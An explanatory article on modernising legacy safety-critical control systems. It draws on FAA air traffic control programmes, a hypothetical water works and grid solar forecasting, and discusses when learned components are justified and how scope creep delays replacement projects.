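# Adding learned components to legacy safety-critical infrastructure, and keeping the scope under control

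## Old control systems, learned components and scope creep

Air traffic control, water works, railways, power plants and emergency dispatch depend on computers that monitor or control something physical. Engineers call this equipment operational technology, to distinguish it from the office computers that handle payroll and email. Much of it is decades old. Public bodies are replacing it piece by piece, and some of the replacement programmes now include software that learns its behaviour from data. This makes the new system's safety harder to demonstrate, because no programmer wrote the rules the software follows. It also adds work to a project that may already be struggling to replace the old system.

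### Safety-critical systems and legacy systems

A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill, injure or cause serious harm. The control that adds chlorine to a water supply is safety-critical, but the water company's billing computer is not, however much the company depends on it. The vocabulary comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that must work correctly to keep people safe. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which reprints the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazardous event threatens.

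A legacy system is one still in service whose technology, documentation or expert staff are running out. Such systems are usually old, but age alone does not make a system legacy. *Information Technology* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), identified the 11 federal systems most in need of modernization among 69 that agencies had put forward. Eight of the 11 use outdated programming languages, and four have unsupported hardware or software. The Treasury's two systems on the list depend on COBOL and assembly language, which fewer and fewer people can maintain.

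Air traffic control has the same problem on a larger scale. *Air Traffic Control* (Krause, 2025), GAO testimony to Congress, reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had rated 51 of its 138 air traffic systems unsustainable and another 54 potentially unsustainable. Of those 105, 40 went into service more than 30 years ago and six more than 60 years ago. The FAA made the assessment after its system for sending urgent notices to aircrew failed in January 2023. During the failure, the FAA held all departing aircraft on the ground for about two hours, and airlines cancelled over 1,300 flights.

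Operators' reasons for keeping old control systems are mostly sound. After 25 years, staff know a controller's faults and how it behaves in a flood or a power cut. The controller also has the approvals it needed, which cover it in its current form. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, notes that an update may require revalidation, and that both the vendor and the user need to test it thoroughly first.

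There may also be no safe time to switch the system off. Many of these processes run continuously, and owners often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. NIST puts the usual life of operational technology at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for ordinary IT. Owners therefore improve, expand or update an existing system far more often than they design a new one. Old equipment may lack the memory and computing power to run anything extra, in which case an addition needs new hardware and a new connection to the old equipment.

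### What a learned component is

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that programmers write. Suppose a programmer writes the rule that a chlorine pump speeds up in proportion to the flow of water. A reviewer can read the rule, and a tester can check the finished program against it. For a learned component, developers gather past readings and the outcomes that followed, run an algorithm that adjusts a model until its outputs fit those records, and test the model on records they held back. Nobody writes down a rule that a reviewer could read or a tester could check the program against. The text that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints describes such functions as driven less by specification than by observation of data, and warns that a model will be wrong about important cases that its training data do not cover.

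Those data are rarely clean. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023), which applied learned prediction to a working drinking-water plant, describes the plant's data as noisy, often incomplete and only a partial view of what is happening. The plant also switches between modes, such as producing water and backwashing (flushing out the filters). A model that starts out accurate may also drift, meaning that it loses accuracy as live data move away from the training data. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, list drift among the main risks of AI in operational technology in guidance they wrote with seven other bodies. They also note that changes to the production process can affect a model's performance.

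Most learned components near plant equipment are fairly modest. K-water, South Korea's national water corporation, has fitted them in 43 treatment plants. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes how they dose coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt clump together and settle. Operators used to choose the dose from laboratory tests, a reference table and experience, and took more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water. Now a program sorts the incoming water into one of ten types by temperature, acidity, cloudiness and conductivity, predicts a dose with regression models, and adjusts the dosing automatically. K-water trains its models on one to three years of data, and they produce new outputs every one to five minutes.

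The learned components use methods such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour comparison. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, typically run on business networks, away from the systems that control equipment such as pumps. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise almost without qualification against using them for safety decisions.

### Five places it can sit

A simple control loop has a sensor, a controller and a device such as a pump or valve. The controller compares the sensor's reading with a target, called the set point, and adjusts the device to close the gap. A person or a supervisory computer chooses the set point. Hazardous plants often also have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and logic, that forces the plant into a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed threshold. NIST explains that designers often keep this system independent so that a failure of the ordinary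 controls does not disable it. A learned component can be added at any of five places.

| Place | What the component does | What stands between its output and the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Offline analysis | Studies stored records, for instance to predict when a pump will need repair | Staff, who plan later work from the results |
| Advice to staff (an advisory function) | Recommends an action | A person, who must accept the action before it takes effect |
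| Setting targets | Sends a set point to a controller | A conventional controller, which engineers can program to reject targets outside fixed bounds |
| Direct control | Moves the valve, pump or signal itself | The protection function, if the plant has one |
| Protection (a protection function) | Brings the plant or traffic to a safe state when a limit is crossed | Nothing, unless a further independent layer exists |

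K-water's models already work in the middle of this range, since they issue chlorine and coagulant rates and also the openings of inlet valves.

The further down the table a component sits, the less chance people usually have to catch its mistakes. Its position is a guide to its autonomy, but only a rough guide to its danger. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), puts autonomy on one axis and the significance of a failure on another. It gives the example of an offline tool that analyses maintenance records from a reactor's turbine plant to find work to cut. Even this tool can affect safety, because less maintenance could cause more spurious turbine trips, which could lead to more reactor shutdowns and put more strain on the reactor's safety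 systems.

TR 5469 has a level for AI that is outside a safety function but can affect it indirectly. A separate level covers AI segregated so that it cannot affect the safety function. AI is hardest to justify in the protection function itself. According to the report, mature functional-safety standards do not deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

### Two kinds of scope creep

Scope creep is growth in what a system must do, or in what people use it for, beyond what its owners agreed to and assessed. It can happen before or after delivery, and it does different damage in each case.

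Requirements grow before delivery, as people ask for another interface or for a forecast alongside the measurement. Each request adds design and testing work and can delay the replacement while the old system continues to age. Krause lists unanticipated requirements among the causes of long delays to NextGen, the FAA's modernization programme. The FAA first planned to finish NextGen by 2025, but by November 2023 it did not expect to finish before 2030. Many NextGen systems depend on one another, so a delay to one delays others.

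Krause also lists complex software, government shutdowns and too little stakeholder involvement, but doesn't estimate how much delay each one caused. The last of these rules out consulting fewer people as an easy cure. Needs that nobody asked about early tend to turn up late, when they cost more to meet.

A system's uses grow after delivery. *Function creep and privacy*, a Dutch study, describes function creep as adding new functions to systems basically intended for other purposes, or linking systems and data that had different functions. The study is about privacy, but in a plant or a control room the problem is that evidence gathered for one use ends up supporting another.

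A learned component's role can also creep from one place in the table to the next. SK ecoplant, a Korean environmental company, had software that suggested operating methods to staff at its water treatment plants and incinerators. The Asia Business Daily reported in *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"* that the software would now choose and carry out the methods without an operator. The company ran experiments first and announced the change, so this was a deliberate decision rather than creep. But if staff at another plant gradually stop reading the recommendations before accepting them, that plant makes much the same move without a code change or an assessment.

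Modernization programmes attract additions partly because money for new systems is rare. US federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on IT, and GAO reports that about 80 percent typically goes on operating and maintaining existing systems. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing three of the ten critical systems that GAO singled out in 2019. The FAA published its first comprehensive plan in 1982 and is still modernizing. One of its replacement programmes, the Advanced Automation System, had requirements that kept growing. Departments add requests to the current programme because they may wait a decade for the next one. Promises of a later phase do little to reassure them when shutdowns and stopgap budgets keep moving the milestones.

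There are also many groups to consult. Krause names airlines, airports, private and business aviation, aircraft manufacturers and aviation professionals as key stakeholders, and each can make reasonable requests. The long gaps between programmes suggest that they fear there will be no second chance, but GAO did not study their motives.

Learned components are especially tempting to add because they usually come with a savings figure. Shin puts K-water's savings at roughly $6.7 million a year. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, gives a similar sum for the 43 plants but calls it a projection. The FAA's delays arose mostly with conventional software, so they are good evidence of how programmes accumulate work but not of how learned models fail.

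### An invented water works

A hypothetical town water works with ordinary parts takes water from a river, lets the dirt settle, filters the water and adds chlorine to kill germs. The water then stands in a tank for a while before going out to the town. Control computers installed in 1998 run the pumps and valves.

Part of the chlorine added to water, called the demand, reacts with substances already in it. The rest, called the residual, disinfects the water. If the works adds 2.0 milligrams per litre and the demand takes up 1.2, the residual is 0.8. Engineers judge disinfection by multiplying the residual by the contact time in minutes, so 30 minutes in the tank at 0.8 gives 24. NHMRC's *A1.8 Chlorination as an example of a critical control point*, part of Australia's drinking-water guidelines, warns that even short periods of poor chlorination can seriously endanger public health. Too much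 chlorine is also a problem. *How Effective is Model Predictive Control in Real-Time Water Quality Regulation?* (2020) links large doses to excess chemical byproducts and to complaints about taste and smell.

At present an operator chooses the dose from laboratory tests and experience. The 1998 computers then maintain it by running the dosing pump faster or slower with the flow of water, and make small corrections from an instrument that measures the residual downstream. If the residual falls too low, an alarm sounds and an operator responds. If it rises to a fixed high limit, a separate hard-wired trip, which is the plant's protection function, stops the dosing. The trip is a simple electrical circuit with its own sensor and no software, and it works whether or not the computers do.

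The manufacturer no longer makes parts for the computers, and the one technician who understands their program will soon retire. The town has found the money to replace the computers. The managers want the same project to add a learned program, trained on the works' own records, that would set the chlorine dose every hour from readings such as the river water's temperature and cloudiness. The program would set a target, and the new control computers would hold the dose to it, as the old ones do with the operator's target. The trip would stay as it is.

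The managers first decide whether the dosing problem needs a learned component. If it does, they should keep that work separate from the computer replacement, which is ideally like-for-like, with new equipment that performs the old functions and adds none. Next comes change impact analysis, which traces the requirements, code, interfaces, procedures and safety arguments that the change affects. This helps show whether the change is significant, meaning that it needs a full safety assessment or prior approval under a regulator's criteria. The managers then gather evidence for a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. They use the evidence to define the operating envelope, the conditions under which the program has been shown to work and may act, and engineers limit its authority to match. Before the program sets any doses, it goes through shadow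 running, in which it runs on live data but has no effect on the plant. Once it is in service, the staff have to watch for drift and keep its uses from spreading. The same order of work suits far larger proposals, including SMART, the FAA's AI tool for planning air traffic.

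## Deciding whether the problem needs a learned component

The managers of the invented water works have combined two problems in one project. Their control computers are wearing out and spare parts are missing, and they also suspect that the works uses more chemicals than it needs. Solving one problem would not solve the other, so the managers have to say which one they want to solve before anyone discusses machine learning. They can then leave the system alone, replace it like for like, add a conventional algorithm (a rule or calculation that engineers write and a reviewer can read), or add a learned component.

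### What each option needs

| Option | Problem it can solve | Evidence the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system alone | None, but it avoids the risks of change | Fault records, stocks of spares and how fast staff use them, retirement dates, recent tests of the backups, and the time a replacement would take |
| Replace it like for like | Equipment that nobody can support for much longer | A full account of what the old system does, including behaviour missing from the manuals, and tests that the new one matches it |
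| Add a conventional algorithm | A job that the present system does badly | A measurement of how badly, and a trial of the algorithm on past records or a simulator |
| Add a learned component | A job that even a good conventional algorithm does badly | A comparison with that algorithm on the same data, plus the extra cost of assurance and upkeep |

An owner needs evidence to justify leaving a system alone, just as they do to justify changing it. The owner should compare how long staff can keep the system going with how long a replacement would take. If the spares will last four years and a replacement takes five, the owner should have started replacing the system a year ago, even if it runs well today.

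The town could also take the options in sequence, replacing its computers now, retuning the dosing controller next year, and reconsidering the learned program once the new equipment has collected a few years of clean records. The town loses little by waiting, unless the learned program would prevent harm in the meantime.

The learned component comes last in the table because it takes more work to justify. Engineers have no written rule to review, so they have to infer from tests what it will do in a flood, and keep testing as the data change. The extra work can be worthwhile, especially when nobody could write an adequate rule, but the owner only knows that after seriously trying the conventional version.

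### The case against standing still

The FAA's 2023 assessment of its air traffic systems is the sort of evidence an owner needs before deciding to wait. Officials graded 138 systems from A to E. Krause gives the criteria for the three worst grades:

- A: significant shortages of spares, a shortfall in the money to sustain the system, and little or no money to refresh its technology.
- B: a significant shortfall in sustainment funding or in capability.
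- C: a possible shortfall in funding or capability, but with money available for a refresh.

The 51 systems with an A or a B count as unsustainable, and the 54 with a C count as potentially unsustainable. Of these 105 systems, 58 are critical to the safety and efficiency of the national airspace.

The grades describe how well the FAA can support a system, not how likely it is to fail soon, and they are only loosely related to age. The 17 systems that GAO identified as especially concerning, all of them unsustainable and critical, ranged from two to 50 years old.

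In May 2024 the FAA did not expect to finish replacing or modernizing any of the 17 systems for at least six years, and expected some to take 10 to 13. Four had no project. For one of these, officials planned to keep the old system running until 2035, when they hoped a larger network programme would replace it, but they had not committed the money. GAO also reviewed 11 investments that needed a formal baseline for cost and schedule. The FAA took an average of four years and seven months to set those baselines, and planned to take an average of 12 years and eight months to finish deployment. An owner that takes this long has to start replacing a system well before it looks worn out.

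In their defence, FAA officials told GAO that the assessment had satisfied them that the agency had enough backup systems to avoid a catastrophic incident. They may well be right about catastrophes, but backups don't prevent serious disruption. Krause reports that when the notice system failed in January 2023, almost 10,000 flights were delayed, on top of the cancellations. A backup can also be missing when staff need it. *FAA Modernization Is Getting Smarter, Faster And More Expensive* (Ryan, 2026) describes how a main telecommunications circuit failed at the Philadelphia approach control centre in September 2026. The FAA then found that unrelated construction work had already cut the backup fibre line, and traffic suffered across the Northeast. An owner who relies on backups therefore needs to test them regularly rather than assume that they work.

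The federal government's other old systems are in a similar position. GAO's 2025 review scored systems on 16 attributes, such as age, vendor support and operating cost, to identify the 11 most pressing cases. They are 23 to 60 years old, and four were already on GAO's 2019 list of critical systems. Seven run with known security weaknesses. At the Environmental Protection Agency, GAO found weaknesses in obsolete hardware that the agency can fix only by replacing the hardware. A complete modernization plan has milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what happens to the old system. Only three of the 11 systems had one, and two had no plan at all. GAO asked Congress to consider requiring such plans, but Congress had not passed a law by February 2026. Most of the 11 are administrative systems, so they are better evidence about planning than about physical danger.

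The FAA is now trying to go much faster. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) examines the Brand New Air Traffic Control System, a programme the Secretary of Transportation announced in May 2025. The first phase covers communications, surveillance, weather and training systems, and the FAA plans to finish it by December 2028. Voice radios should arrive nine years earlier than first planned. By May 2026 the FAA reported that it had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 old copper lines with fibre. But it had 11,389 separate project schedules and no master schedule, so it was booking work for different projects at the same sites without much thought for the controllers there. It also had no reliable estimate of the full cost. The second phase, which includes new automation to track aircraft and optimize traffic, has no start or finish date. GAO warned that the FAA could repeat its history of delays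 and have to keep relying on failure-prone systems. View from Arch Street's *FAA Modernization Faces Cost and Schedule Risks* (2026) connected this warning with the nationwide ground stop of November 2026.

Replacing the system is also risky. GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2025) reports that federal IT investments too often fail or overrun while contributing little to agencies' missions. An owner who abandons a working system for a replacement project that fails has lost the money and several years of the old system's remaining life.

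The FAA evidence is a strong argument for replacing old equipment soon but a weak one for giving it new functions. Among the 105 poorly rated systems, the FAA reported difficulty finding people with the right knowledge for 62 and parts for 61. In one case technicians were taking spares apart to salvage components. Only 11 systems no longer met the agency's needs, though that number may be too low, since a B rating can also mean a shortfall in capability. Even so, like-for-like replacement can fix most of the reported problems. Similarly, 42 of the FAA's 64 modernization investments were for refreshing technology, buying more of the same components or sustaining existing systems, without adding new capability.

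### What operators have gained from learned components

When the job itself needs improving, the owner should look for measured results from similar equipment. The most important things to check are what the learned component replaced and whether a good conventional method could have produced much of the same gain.

One of the better-documented cases is from NESO, the National Energy System Operator, which balances supply and demand on Great Britain's electricity grid. Solar output can change quickly as clouds move, and NESO holds power stations in reserve in case its forecasts are wrong. From 2021 it worked with Open Climate Fix, a non-profit developer, on a learned forecasting system now called Quartz Solar. According to NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026), the system takes in satellite images, weather forecasts and live readings of solar output. It uses a neural network for the first six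 hours of the forecast, blends in a decision-tree model between six and eight hours, and uses only the decision-tree model after that.

In an early test, the developers trained their models on data from 2020 and tried them on data from 2021. For forecasts up to two hours ahead, the best model was off by an average of 233 megawatts of national solar output, compared with 650 for NESO's existing forecast. By the end of the project's third stage, Quartz had errors 38 and 39 percent lower than those of two forecasts that the control room was using. Quartz was wrong by a gigawatt on 5 percent of days, compared with 23 percent for one of those two forecasts.

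The supplier's headline figure is less helpful. Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) describes Quartz as 2.8 times more accurate than NESO's previous tools, which is the ratio of 650 to 233 from the early test of very short forecasts. By the same measure, a 38 percent lower error would make a forecast about 1.6 times as accurate, which is still a large improvement.

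NESO compared Quartz with its older forecasts, but its closing report gives no comparison with a strong conventional method, which leaves some doubt about where the gain came from. According to Open Climate Fix, traditional methods rely on weather predictions that update only every few hours, whereas Quartz also uses live satellite images. Some of the improvement may be due to the images, which a conventional program could use too. Optical flow, for example, measures how clouds have moved between successive images and projects them forward. *Intraday spatiotemporal PV power prediction at national scale* (Lanzilao and Meyer, 2026) compares deep-learning, optical-flow and weather-model forecasts in the same test. The satellite-based models were more accurate than an established set of weather forecasts, even after the researchers corrected those forecasts for bias, so the images seem valuable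 in their own right. If owners give a learned program a new sensor in a trial, they should give it to the conventional controller as well.

The financial savings are estimates. The project's success criteria included a measured change in balancing costs, but NESO used a rule of thumb to estimate that better forecasts would save over £40 million a year. After running the forecasts on past data, it also estimated that holding less reserve would save up to £30 million a year. Open Climate Fix describes its £30 million figure as a minimum and attributes it to imbalance costs.

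Even so, Quartz was probably a good decision. If a conventional method could have captured nine-tenths of the £40 million, the remaining £4 million a year would still be several times the recorded development cost. NESO's *PV Nowcasting* lists spending of £500,000, and the closing report records extensions that added another £538,500. Forecast errors are also fairly easy to manage. Engineers consult the forecasts on a screen, and NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* describes their use in deciding how much reserve to hold, so people and spare generating capacity can make up for a poor forecast.

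The project also shows what upkeep a learned component can need. The team had to rework its data when the source of its solar readings redrew its regions. A leap year broke small parts of the code. Programs gave different results on local and cloud computers, and staff turnover at NESO made communication harder. The service was available more than 99.5 percent of the time, which is good for a forecasting tool but could still mean up to 44 hours of downtime a year. A control room can use an older forecast for an hour, but a program that sets chlorine doses needs a fallback that takes over immediately, which engineers also have to build and test.

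The gain was smaller in a second solar case. *SolarBoost* (2025) describes a learned system that forecasts the output of small, scattered solar installations in a province of eastern China. At nine each morning, it shows grid operators the next day's forecast on a screen. Average accuracy rose from 95.7 percent with the previously deployed methods to 96.3 percent, which cut the error by about a seventh. The developers say that over 90 days the system saved 63.89 million kilowatt-hours of solar power, worth $0.41 million, that the grid would otherwise have rejected. That is less than one US cent per kilowatt-hour, so a buyer would want to know how they valued it. All the figures come from the developers, and a buyer can't tell from the name "previously deployed methods" whether those methods were good.

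Pump scheduling already has strong conventional methods. Water companies try to fill their tanks when electricity is cheap without letting levels fall too low. *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this with equations instead of training. The program predicts tank levels, allows for errors in the demand forecast up to a fixed bound, and repeatedly works out a pumping plan that stays within the limits. In a simulation of the network in Randers, a Danish town, it kept within those limits better than two simpler forms of predictive control. The simulation is little evidence of savings in a working plant, but the method is a reasonable example of what a learned pump scheduler should have to beat.

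The same question applies to K-water's savings in water treatment. If K-water measured those savings against its operators' earlier manual dosing, they include the benefits of both automation and learning, and only a trial against a well-tuned conventional controller could separate the two.

### Costing the choice at the water works

The town's managers have an easier calculation than NESO did, because they can try both methods on the same plant. Suppose the works spends £400,000 a year on chemicals. Trials suggest that a retuned conventional controller would save 6 percent, or £24,000 a year, and the learned program 8 percent, or £32,000.

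The town can get £24,000 of the £32,000 without any machine learning, although a supplier could truthfully advertise the full amount. The learned program adds only £8,000 a year, which has to pay for its extra assurance and upkeep.

Those extras could easily cost more. Imagine that the safety work before the program starts costs £60,000 more than it would for the retuned controller, and that the town spreads this over ten years. Checking data, retraining, retesting and maintaining the fallback cost a further £15,000 a year. Then the yearly sum, ignoring interest, is:

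extra saving − extra upkeep − (extra assurance ÷ years of use)

= £8,000 − £15,000 − £6,000 = −£13,000

If the managers had ignored retuning and compared the program with the present dosing, they would have started from £32,000 and found a profit of £11,000 instead of a loss.

The trial results will be uncertain, so the managers should also check whether a plausible error would change the answer. If each saving could be off by up to one percentage point, the gap between them could be anywhere from zero to four points. At best, the learned program would then save an extra £16,000 a year, less than the £21,000 it costs. On these figures, the town should replace its computers like for like, retune the controller and leave the learned program out.

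The answer might be the opposite for a bigger works. With the same costs and a two-point advantage, the program would break even at a chemical bill of £1.05 million a year. Scale also made the grid forecast easier to justify, since its savings grow with the size of the grid and most of the development work does not. A company with many treatment plants could share some of the costs between them, though each plant would still need tests on its own water.

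A safety benefit could change the conclusion at the small works too. Suppose storms sometimes wash material into the river that uses up chlorine very quickly. With a dose of 2.0 milligrams per litre, the demand jumps from 1.2 to 1.9, and the residual falls from 0.8 to 0.1. After 30 minutes in the tank, the measure of disinfection is 3 instead of 24. The instrument downstream will detect the fall, but by then some poorly disinfected water has gone through. If the learned program can recognize these storms an hour earlier from a combination of temperature, cloudiness and conductivity, it provides a benefit beyond any saving on chemicals. If one such incident happened every ten years and cost £500,000 in emergency work and illness, the average cost would be £50,000 a year. Preventing even half of that would cover the program's extra costs.

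The managers would have to show that only the learned program can do this. Engineers should first test a simple conductivity alarm, or a rule that combines two readings, on the same past storms. They should count false alarms as well as hits, because operators soon stop trusting an alarm that sounds every week. The records may also contain very few storms. If there are three and the program detects all three, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

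If the program passes, the managers have justified using it only to give a warning. An operator who hears about the storm an hour early can raise the dose by hand, so the program never needs to set it.

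## Keeping the replacement separate from new functions

If the town wants the storm warning, the managers could include it in the contract for the new control computers, or replace the computers first and buy the warning later. A single contract looks cheaper because the engineers will already be on site. In the 1980s, the FAA's Advanced Automation System (AAS) took the combined approach on a far larger scale, joining the replacement of ageing air traffic computers with a long list of new functions. The FAA had spent about $2.6 billion by the time it broke up the programme in 1994, and about $1.5 billion of that was of no use to the projects that followed.

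### What the FAA set out to build

American controllers work in three kinds of facility. Towers handle aircraft on and around an airport, terminal facilities handle approaches and departures, and en-route centres handle the flight in between. The FAA wanted AAS to replace the computers and workstations in all of them. It also wanted new software to cope with more traffic, including a function called AERA that would find conflict-free routes and save the airlines fuel. And it planned to merge about 230 terminal and en-route facilities into 23, so the equipment had to suit control rooms that did not exist yet.

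GAO described the programme's five segments to Congress in April 1993, and its *Evolution and Status of FAA's Automation Program* (1998) reports what happened to them.

| Segment | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Peripheral Adapter Module Replacement Item | Replace the equipment that connects en-route centres to radars and other outside systems | In service at all en-route centres by 1993 |
| Initial Sector Suite System (ISSS) | Replace controllers' workstations at en-route centres and add electronic flight strips | The FAA scaled it back in 1994 and renamed it the Display System Replacement |
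| Terminal Advanced Automation System | Replace computers and workstations at terminal facilities | The FAA cancelled it in 1994 and bought a system called STARS instead |
| Tower Control Computer Complex | Put new workstations in selected towers | The FAA scaled it back in 1994 and cancelled it in 1997 |
| Area Control Computer Complex | Replace the main "Host" computers, serve the merged facilities and run AERA | The FAA cancelled it in 1994 |

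The only segment the FAA finished was the simplest one, and it mostly replaced existing communications equipment.

The FAA also required that key systems be out of action for no more than three seconds a year, an availability of 99.99999 percent. The requirement for the existing equipment allowed two hours. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Advance Automation System* (1998), an audit from the FAA's parent department, the contractor, IBM, tried to meet the new limit with a very complicated software design. The programs had to monitor themselves and recover from failures without losing data, while completing hundreds of functions within seconds.

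The three-second limit was also one reason the FAA planned to give terminal controllers dual consoles. The other was a requirement to display electronic versions of the paper flight strips that controllers had always marked by hand. Each strip shows one aircraft's route, altitude and clearances. When the FAA dropped both requirements in 1994, it could go back to replacing consoles one for one.

The replacement program was ambitious partly because the FAA argued in 1981 that its equipment could not handle the traffic expected after the late 1980s. By 1993 it thought that the same equipment, with upgrades, would last until 2000 and perhaps longer.

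### From contract to break-up

IBM won the production contract in July 1988, after a four-year design competition with Hughes Aircraft. GAO had advised the FAA in 1986 to test prototypes of the critical parts under realistic conditions before awarding the contract. Instead, as GAO reported in July 1990, the FAA let both companies go through major design reviews before they had finished analyzing the requirements. A year after IBM started work, roughly 135 questions about what ISSS should do were still open, and the schedule had slipped by 13 months.

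By March 1993 ISSS was about three years late. The contract called for 210 workstations running together, but IBM could run only 56, and only for short periods. That month GAO told Congress that groups of users had judged the electronic flight strips not "operationally suitable". A year later an FAA task force expected a further delay of 20 months.

The FAA restructured the programme in June 1994, relaxing or dropping six requirements that it believed were needlessly driving up the cost. It raised the allowed downtime from three seconds to five minutes and kept the paper strips. It also dropped a training system that would have reproduced the entire control room, and a feature for replaying flight tracks at ten times normal speed. Besides the $1.5 billion in wasted work, GAO counted $655 million for four interim projects that kept the old equipment running. GAO also found that delays from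 the restructuring had added $46 million to the cost of a separate project for controllers' voice communications.

### Where the familiar figures come from

*Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Advanced Automation System (AAS)*, by Hilburn, Squires and colleagues, is a one-page case study in an online handbook of systems engineering. It is convenient to quote, but some of its figures are more reliable than others.

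The availability requirement, the final estimate of as much as $7 billion and the delay of up to eight years all come from the inspector general's 1998 audit. Hilburn and colleagues rely on a weaker source, a 2006 conference paper, for the claim that the FAA made over 500 changes to the ISSS requirements in 1990, forcing programmers to rewrite 150,000 lines of code at a cost of $242 million. The sum is probably real but attributed to the wrong cause. In March 1991, GAO reported that the FAA had modified the AAS contract 63 times, which raised its estimated cost by about $242 million. The claim also implies a cost of about $1,600 a line, whereas the case study gives the price the FAA paid as $700 to $900.

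A safer figure for the cost of changing requirements is $219.2 million, which Flight Safety Foundation (1992) quotes from another GAO report.

Software volatility counts all code that programmers add, modify or delete to meet the requirements. By 1994 the rate for ISSS was about 100 percent, which the DOT Office of Inspector General explains as every line needing one rewrite on average. Programmers may rewrite code because a requirement has changed or because their first attempt failed to meet it, so the rate shows how unsettled the software was but not how much the scope had grown.

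The cost totals need care because some include research and others don't. The case study and the audit both report a rise of 23 percent, from $4.8 billion in 1988 to $5.9 billion in late 1993, but only the 1988 figure includes research. *Advanced Automation System*, a GAO testimony (Li, 1994), excludes $436 million of research throughout, which makes the rise 37 percent, from $4.3 billion to $5.9 billion. The task force then put the likely total between $6.5 billion and $7.3 billion. GAO's later figure of "as much as $7.6 billion" is roughly the top of that range with the research added back.

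### How one late requirement spreads

IBM was designing ISSS on the assumption that each en-route centre would move from its old control room to the new one all at once. In 1990 the FAA decided it wanted to move one sector (a block of airspace that one small team controls) at a time, so that some controllers could stay on the old equipment while others tried the new. The request was sensible because it made the changeover less risky. GAO recorded that the FAA and IBM were discussing how much extra time the change would need. The first three steps below are a reconstruction of the engineering work such a request involves, and the last three follow GAO's account of the programme.

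1. Designers have to let old and new workstations run side by side. A controller on one must be able to hand an aircraft to a controller on the other, so both need the same flight data at the same moment.
2. Programmers reopen code that already worked, because they wrote it for a room in which every workstation was new. They also have to decide what happens if one half of a mixed room fails.
3. Testers repeat the tests that the earlier code had passed, and add new ones for rooms at different stages of the changeover.
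4. The repeated tests hold up others. IBM had allowed ten months for formal software testing and corrections, with many overlapping activities, and a slip in one could delay all of ISSS.
5. Later segments wait. They needed the ISSS workstations and software, so FAA officials expected the rest of AAS to slip by about as much as ISSS did.
6. The old equipment stays in use. Almost 70 percent of the large, busy terminal facilities that GAO surveyed had already seen aircraft information vanish from screens, displays flicker or computers respond late.

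A longer programme also gives people more time to ask for new functions. In 1993, with ISSS three years late, the FAA was looking for a way to move AERA from the final segment into ISSS. GAO thought this would be a positive step if it was technically feasible, because the airlines were short of money and would save fuel. Li cites an estimate from an earlier study that the final segment and AERA would bring airlines more than $1 billion in benefits over three years. The new functions therefore had strong supporters, but the airlines would have to wait for most of their benefits if the FAA replaced the old equipment first.

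Cutting scope late also costs money. In 1993 the FAA dropped most of its plan to merge facilities. Li reports that the agency then needed about $100 million more to redesign the terminal segment, and about $350 million for some 170 systems at the facilities that would stay separate.

AAS had no learned components, but the same steps would apply to them, and the second and third steps would probably be harder. The town's storm-warning program would learn from records made by the 1998 computers. If the new computers take readings more often or average them differently, its developers may have to retrain it. Retraining can change a model's answers in conditions unrelated to the original change, so testers can't safely check only the conditions that the change affected. If the developers build the program during the replacement, they may have to retrain and retest it several times. Starting after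 the replacement would give them a settled source of data.

### What followed the break-up

The project to replace the en-route workstations went well once the FAA reduced its requirements. The FAA scaled ISSS back to resemble the existing workstations more closely, kept the paper strips, and called the result the Display System Replacement. In March 1998 GAO found that the project was within budget and on schedule, with the first centre due to start using the new system in October and the last in May 2000.

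However, no centre was using the equipment yet when GAO reported. The schedule had already slipped from the FAA's 1994 dates by one month for the first centre and four months for the last, and the first centre was nearly five years behind the original contract. The project also inherited $412 million worth of hardware and software from the ISSS contract, so its cost does not show what a plain replacement would have cost from the start.

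STARS, the replacement for the terminal segment, shows that even like-for-like replacement can be difficult. The FAA planned a first version with the same functions as the old equipment and meant to add enhancements later, but the schedule still slipped. By February 1998 the software was 50 percent larger than estimated in November 1996. Programmers were producing 130 lines of code a month each, against an original target of 240. Controllers who tried the equipment raised 98 concerns about how they would work with it. The FAA had meanwhile added an early display version for one Washington airport, which created more testing when little time was left.

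By 2004 the estimated cost had grown from $940 million to $1.46 billion, for only 50 sites instead of 172. GAO attributed much of the growth to "requirements creep" at the FAA. It noted that the Defense Department, which was buying the same system, had found the initial version satisfactory as deployed. This suggests that the FAA could have managed without some of its additions, though military facilities may not need the same things as busy civilian ones. At least one of the controllers' 98 concerns was a reasonable worry about safety, because a pull-down menu hid the positions of aircraft. A team that finds such a problem late should fix it, but it would be cheaper to let controllers try the screens before settling the design.

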